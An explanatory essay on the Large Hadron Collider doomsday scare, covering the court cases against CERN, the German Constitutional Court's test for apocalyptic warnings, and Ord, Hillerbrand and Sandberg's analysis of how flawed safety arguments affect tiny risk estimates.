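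The court let the suit continue, although some accounts say it threw out the whole case on the day it arrived. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward* dates the decision to 29 August and reports that the court refused interim measures, an emergency order to keep the LHC off while the case went on. The headline of Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* suggests a full rejection, but the article notes that the court still had to decide on the right to life. A reader of the legal blog Conflict of Laws (2008) copied out a press report in which the court's spokeswoman said that nothing now barred CERN from going ahead, but that the applicants "can continue with this case". More than a year later, Johnson wrote that no lawsuit over the LHC had yet produced an opinion on the merits.

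Scientists working on the LHC received death threats in September 2008, along with e-mails and telephone calls demanding that they stop. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, a 16-year-old girl took her own life on 10 September, the day of the switch-on, after a television news channel's predictions of doomsday distressed her. CERN only sent beams around the ring that day, and the first collisions came 14 months later.

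Much of the Western press treated the fear as a curiosity and quoted physicists who dismissed it. Most politicians did not get involved, though Romania's Conservative Party held a protest in Bucharest. Rössler was due to meet the Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, in August, but the meeting did not take place, reportedly because Couchepin's side thought the critics would use it for publicity.

### The German test

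Rössler's ideas got their most serious legal hearing when a German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, sued her own government. She wanted Germany to use its membership of CERN to hold the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached. The administrative court in Cologne refused her an emergency order two days before the switch-on. The higher administrative court in Münster rejected her appeals in November and December, and she then went to Germany's highest court. She claimed that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left. Her reasons included an "atto-quasar" and superfluidity, which closely match Rössler's miniquasar and his explanation of why neutron stars survive.

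The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to take up her complaint on 18 February 2010, but it gave its reasons in 30 numbered paragraphs, which address what a government owes its citizens when someone predicts a catastrophe. The court derives a state duty to protect life from the constitutional right to life. Under this duty, the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. "Apocalyptic" harm must be practically ruled out by the standards of current science. If there is a coherent possibility of such harm that experts discuss or cannot completely exclude, the state must take precautions, and if it is involved in the activity, it must stop taking part.

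That is a strict standard, and Germany was involved. But complainants first have to make a coherent case that a danger exists, and here the judges set several conditions:

- General distrust of the laws of physics is not enough.
- The complainant must deal with attempts to refute the warning, at a level of argument that suits the field.
- The supporting assumptions must not contradict what the field has established.
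- Others must be able to check the proposed chain of causes independently, so a story invented for one particular experiment will not do.
- Asking the state to disprove the warning does not count as supporting it.

The last condition rules out Rössler's usual demand that somebody either refute him or stop the machine. The judges added that these conditions apply however large the feared disaster. Otherwise anyone could stop any research project by composing a suitable warning, and officials could not tell warnings they should follow up from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". Science cannot remove all uncertainty, and in the court's view everybody in a technological society has to live with what remains.

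The woman's case failed on several of these points. The judges noted that the LHC's safety did not depend on the theorem she cited and that, by her own account, she had neither published her other ideas nor worked them out even in outline. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that the court found she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen.

The test works well for Rössler's claims, and the judges could apply it without assessing the physics themselves. Plaga's argument would have been harder for them. He started from a published model, described a mechanism that others could check and did check, and answered his critics, so a complaint built on his paper might have satisfied the conditions and come under the much stricter rule about apocalyptic harm. The judges would probably then have relied on another part of their decision, which leaves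 the government to weigh scientific disputes and lets courts check only whether it did so responsibly. The judges' summary of the science isn't careful. Before discussing white dwarfs and neutron stars, it includes the argument that cosmic rays have always struck the atmosphere harmlessly, which CERN's experts had found inadequate for neutral black holes.

All this concerned only the emergency order. The Constitutional Court had correctly predicted that the main case would not finish before the LHC reached the energies the woman feared. In January 2011 Rössler addressed his summary of results to the Cologne court, among others, and asked it to forbid the LHC's restart until a safety conference had met. Cologne ruled against the woman on 27 January, and Münster rejected her appeal in October 2012. According to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012), the Münster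 judges saw "no evidence to doubt the correctness" of CERN's safety reports. By then the LHC had been running at 7 and then 8 TeV for two and a half years.

The Münster ruling makes Johnson's remark about the merits slightly out of date, because the judges did reach a view on whether the LHC was dangerous, although they adopted CERN's.

### Johnson's questions for a judge

Johnson asked what a judge should do if a case like this got past questions of jurisdiction. He expected more such cases, and listed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificially intelligent machines among the possible subjects.

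A judge who doesn't understand the physics would normally call experts, but the people who understand it have built careers on it. CERN counted nearly 9,000 physicists in its experiments and boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. Critics have a stake too, if they believe a black hole will kill them. Johnson doubted that a court should admit any testimony from particle physicists.

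Cost-benefit analysis does no better. In its simplest form, a judge should stop the machine if

p · L > B

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss and B is what society gives up by stopping. Suppose B is the LHC's construction cost of $5.84 billion. For L, take the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008 at $7 million each, roughly the value American regulators then put on a life. L is then about $47 quadrillion, and the judge should stop the LHC if p is above one in 8 million. If L also covers everyone who would have been born later, it has no agreed limit, and the threshold sinks towards zero. Almost any p is then enough, including one that a plaintiff has made up.

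No one has a usable figure for p, the probability of disaster, either. CERN's advisers had in effect put it at zero, while Wagner told the comedian John Oliver in 2009 that it was 50 percent, because the disaster would either happen or it wouldn't. With estimates this far apart, a judge who applied the formula would only be restating the opinion of whichever expert he or she chose to believe.

Johnson proposed that the judge examine how the safety case came about and ask how likely it is to be wrong for each of four reasons. The underlying theory may be defective. The scientists may have done faulty work, such as a miscalculation. They may have been credulous or neglectful, accepting their colleagues' beliefs and not looking hard for problems. Finally, money, careers and loyalty may have biased them.

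The question about theory is awkward for CERN. In nine years, physicists had twice changed their main reason for not fearing black holes from colliders. They first said that no collider could make them, then that they would evaporate, and in 2008 that white dwarfs survive. A judge can follow this history without knowing any relativity, and might reasonably wonder how long the 2008 argument would last.

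But to answer that, the judge has to know what the argument relies on. The white-dwarf argument doesn't rely on black holes evaporating, so the old doubt about Hawking radiation doesn't undermine it. Other doubts could, such as Plaga's about the lightest black holes, and the judge can't tell which doubts matter without the physics that Johnson hoped judges could avoid.

His approach has a more general weakness. Every large experiment involves careers, unfinished theories and people who make mistakes, and the four questions set no limit on how much of this is acceptable. They also test only the case for safety, and a poor safety case doesn't show that there is a danger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out this distinction formally. A judge who stopped the LHC because its safety group worked at CERN would have done so for a reason unrelated to black holes.

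Still, the question of bias was worth raising in the German courts, which accepted the government's assessment without asking who had written the reports behind it. If they had asked, the sensible remedy would have been to order outside physicists to redo the calculations, which would have cost a tiny fraction of what it would cost to leave the collider idle.

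## Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg on flawed safety arguments, 2008 to 2026

In October 2008, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how far anyone should trust the conclusions about the LHC's safety that CERN's physicists had reached and judges had relied on. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) used the collider as a test case for a problem that affects every calculation of a very unlikely disaster. Ord lectured on it at an Oxford conference the same year, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research* in March 2010.

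Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the people who wrote it may have made a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it isn't, which is an argument failure. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|¬A) · P(¬A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies P(X|A) and nothing else. Its authors can't get round this by adding a chapter on their own fallibility, because that chapter might be wrong too.

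In the paper's main example, the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The second half of the formula is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the reported 10⁻⁹, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The same correction makes no practical difference to an ordinary risk, changing a reported 10 percent, for example, to 9.99 percent. A mistake can make a risk look too high as easily as too low, but a risk reported as below one in a billion can hardly be overstated by much in absolute terms. The stakes matter too, because an extra one-in-a-million chance is worth worrying about if a billion people might die, but not if one house might burn down.

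Experts who declare a disaster impossible are claiming that P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) can still be above zero. CERN preferred claims of this kind. Johnson reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that CERN's chief scientific officer explained in 2007 that officials had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small. When a colleague remarked that John Ellis, a member of LSAG, had wisely avoided the word "probability" in a talk on the LHC's safety, Ellis answered "Absolutely".

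### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) · P(M|T) · P(C)

T means that the theory is good enough for the purpose, M that the model built on it is good enough, and C that the calculations are correct. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, and the model is a particular set of bodies with their positions, speeds and masses.

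Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was helping to keep it warm. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of modelling. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's expected metric ones. Castle Bravo is the uncomfortable case for CERN, because the bomb's designers were excellent physicists who knew they were working on something dangerous.

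Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used error rates in science and medicine to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues concluded that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation, and that P(¬A), the probability that an argument is flawed, is above 1 in 1,000 for many arguments.

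These rates measure different things, and none comes from particle physics. Most of the errors in the 11 percent were slips in rounding or copying, which seldom overturn a conclusion. If ¬A includes every such slip, P(¬A) is high but P(X|¬A) is tiny. If ¬A covers only mistakes that invalidate the argument, P(¬A) is lower. It would be wrong to combine a high P(¬A) from the broad definition with a high P(X|¬A) from the narrow one. Johnson comes close to this when he borrows error rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 for the LHC's safety case and treats them as most of the upper bound on the risk, although he adds that a faulty assessment wouldn't make the machine dangerous.

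### Thirty steps to a strangelet

During the earlier scare over RHIC, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) tried to put an upper limit on the risk from strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the Earth. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they noted a gap in the cosmic-ray argument like the one CERN later had to address. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray striking the Moon would move so fast that it would probably break up before doing any harm.

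Dar and colleagues turned to pairs of cosmic rays that collide nearly head-on in space and could leave a strangelet moving slowly. It would come to rest in the gas between the stars, end up inside a new star and destroy it in something like a supernova. Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. They calculated that a star like the Sun would gather about 10¹⁶p of them. Strangelets would then destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶p stars a year in a galaxy of 25 billion stars, averaged over 10 billion years. Galaxies have at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. So p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

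Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this reasoning. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument has a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the calculated limit. The count is a little unfair to Dar and colleagues, who chose pessimistic values, so a modest error in one number would not have mattered. However, pessimistic values don't guard against a step that is mistaken in principle.

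Dar and colleagues also misread their own result when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to one over 500 million years, so their limit allows a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. Brookhaven's own panel had made a worse mistake in the first version of its report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000). By Kent's account, that version described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed the phrase and said that it relied mainly on theoretical arguments.

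Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population. Over RHIC's planned ten years, Dar and colleagues' main figure allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the panel's most cautious revised figure allowed 60,000. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that this multiplication was "absurd". It is standard risk analysis, though Kent stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. (Kent made a slip of his own. His published paper doubled the panel's worst figure, and he corrected it in 2015 after Johnson queried it. The correction made no difference to his argument.)

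### Why being alive is weak evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival for more than four billion years is less reassuring than people often think, because nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed long ago.

The laws of nature might make planets safe, or they might produce some process that destroys all but one planet in a million before anyone evolves there. In a large enough universe, astronomers would evolve in either case, and all of them would live on planets that had survived. Finding their planet intact therefore wouldn't tell them which laws they live under. Tegmark and Bostrom suggested that something might sterilise the average cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years and that ours might have been lucky.

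They needed evidence that would look different if the laws of physics made catastrophes frequent, and chose the time of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. From this they calculated that natural catastrophes occur at most once per billion years. Natural collisions should cause such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

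That December, Kent (2005) replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the correction itself contained "a fundamental error". If a danger begins only when a planet forms, as with asteroid impacts, a late planet has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as an early one, so the Earth's formation date carries no information about the risk. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They keep the argument from the Earth's age only for the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and rely on other planets and old stars for the other risks. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand, because the Brookhaven panel had conceded that on cautious assumptions it might be only ten, a point he credited to Plaga, who later criticised CERN. Tegmark and Bostrom still use a thousand in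 the extended version.

Ord and colleagues present the episode as a flaw that went unnoticed for RHIC's first five years and that Tegmark and Bostrom then promptly fixed. They warn that the fix could be wrong too but don't mention Kent's reply, which would have strengthened their example. They also overstate how damaging the flaw was. Dar and colleagues had counted explosions of other stars, and losing a distant star would not have prevented anyone from evolving here. The white dwarfs in CERN's safety case are good evidence for the same reason.

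Researchers still disagree about the size of the selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that it makes people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that wipe out observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that it biases the historical record.

### A limit for the LHC

CERN had published no probability for the LHC, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a number of deaths that people might accept. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a limit of l expected deaths, the formula requires

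P(X|¬A) · P(¬A) ≤ l / (6.5 × 10⁹)

For a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's contains a serious error, the chance of disaster if CERN's argument fails must be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a further argument. They said the safety report "should not be the final word", although they expected the LHC to go ahead.

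A limit of 1,000 expected deaths is generous. Kent doubted that RHIC would have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argued from British rules on nuclear waste that the chance of destroying the Earth should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. If the LHC's limit is a single expected death, 1 in 650 becomes 1 in 650,000. But the inequality leaves out the research's possible benefits. Kent accepted that a discovery might one day save many lives and so could justify a small risk, but he denied that it could make the risk negligible.

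At the conference where Ord lectured, Mangano offered a much more comforting number, which Johnson reports as a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson explains in a footnote that this is the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. The star's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence that the LHC can't make them, provided that Mangano was right about the star, the cosmic rays and how a black hole would behave inside the star. Even a one in a billion chance that he was wrong would make the 10⁻⁴⁰ irrelevant.

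Ord and colleagues nevertheless praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers. The first argument rests on the decay of black holes, the second on their electric charge, and the third on evidence from slow growth and dense stars. There is cause for concern only if all three fail.

How much this helps depends on whether the layers can fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three layers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single mistake that defeats all of them, such as a wrong assumption about gravity at short range, the chance of total failure rises to about 1 in 1,000. A fourth layer exposed to the same mistake would not reduce it.

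In the real case, the first two layers depend on nearly the same physics. The observations of stars are more independent, but physicists still need a theory of gravity to work out what a black hole would do to a star. Kent had raised the same difficulty about combining theory and observation in the case of RHIC.

### What if CERN was wrong?

P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues admitted that they "really have very little idea" what it is.

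In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the essayist Scott Alexander suggested that if an argument turns out to be worthless, you should return to what you believed before you heard it. If a computer model gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election, but the program has a bug, your estimate returns to about 50 percent. An argument that you trust at 99 percent can therefore lower your estimate of a risk by a factor of at most about a hundred, however small the number it produces. This limit doesn't prevent you from giving any one player in a billion-player lottery a one in a billion chance of winning, because that was your estimate before you heard any argument.

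The question for the LHC is therefore how likely the end of the world seemed before anyone wrote a safety report. Some physicists thought the question silly. Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that the collider had a minuscule probability of making "dragons that might eat us up". Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that their reasoning would forbid anyone to drop a pencil. They replied that no plausible mechanism connects a falling pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel. This is a good answer. Their further claim, that their method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed, is weaker because the formula can be correct while the numbers people put into it are nonsense.

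Physicists had published a mechanism in 2001 by which the LHC could make black holes, but they had none for pencils or dragons. The mechanism requires extra dimensions of a suitable size, and people can estimate the chance that these exist. Without them, the LHC makes no black holes, and the Earth is safe from them even if all three layers of CERN's argument are wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of such dimensions is 1 in 1,000. Then P(X|¬A) is below 0.1 percent, and the LHC passes the test with the limit of 1,000 deaths. But if Giddings and Mangano's argument fails, physicists have probably misunderstood something about gravity, so the 1 in 1,000 may be wrong as well. Still, Ord and colleagues asked for this sort of argument, and it has become more convincing because the LHC has found no sign of strong gravity.

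The paper neither mentions nor cites Rössler. Ord and colleagues trace the doubts about evaporation to Dimopoulos and Landsberg's suggestion that colliders could test Hawking radiation, which led critics to ask whether CERN could simply assume it. The paper's argument doesn't depend on Rössler's claims, since it requires only that CERN might be mistaken. It doesn't support them either, because his theorem would be wrong even if Giddings and Mangano had made an error. The theorem is therefore no reason to raise P(X|¬A).

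Ord and colleagues point out that their reasoning also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The risk in their opening example is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million. That is a tenth of the paper's figure but still a hundred times the reported one.

### Red teams and later uses

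Early online coverage missed the paper's subtlety. In January 2009 KentuckyFC wrote on the technology site Slashdot, in *Miscalculation Invalidates LHC Safety Assurances*, that Oxford physicists had found "a massive miscalculation". They had not looked for a miscalculation or found one. Even the Oxford Martin School's web page on the paper says it concluded that the LHC's risks are larger than the official estimates, although CERN had given no estimate to compare them with.

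Ord and colleagues wanted other people to redo the calculations independently, and preferably to reach the same answer from different theories and models. They also took up the physicist Francesco Calogero's proposal, made in 2000, to split the experts into two teams. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, a red team tries to show that the danger is real, and they criticise each other's work and revise it in several rounds. Ord and colleagues thought such methods could often make errors less likely by several orders of magnitude, but they gave no evidence for this. They also suggested checking a risk estimate against smaller and more common accidents of the same kind, which is little use for black holes because there is no record of small accidents.

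In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) had already done a red team's work on the Brookhaven case, looking for ways the limits could fail and finding several, some of them new. Plaga did the same for the LHC. Both were volunteers, and nobody was obliged to answer everything they raised. The blue team's attitude was also a problem. In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that there was "no scientific motivation" for the safety reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion", although he agreed that the community had a right to expect them.

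In 2026 people still distinguish between the confidence an argument gives and the confidence it deserves, often drawing on Alexander's essay. A critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, linked to the essay in January, as did a map of the debate over AI and human extinction in May. In 2024 a writer cited the essay in a discussion of the origin of COVID-19.

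In 2017 Johnson applied the paper to law, using it to support his earlier proposal that judges examine the people behind a safety case rather than its numbers. He also advised judges to trust simple arguments more than complicated ones, which leave more room for bias, and to compare what scientists say in defence of an experiment with what they say about the same physics elsewhere. CERN's 2003 report does badly on this last comparison because it relied on Hawking radiation two years after Dimopoulos and Landsberg had proposed using the LHC to test whether that theory was right.
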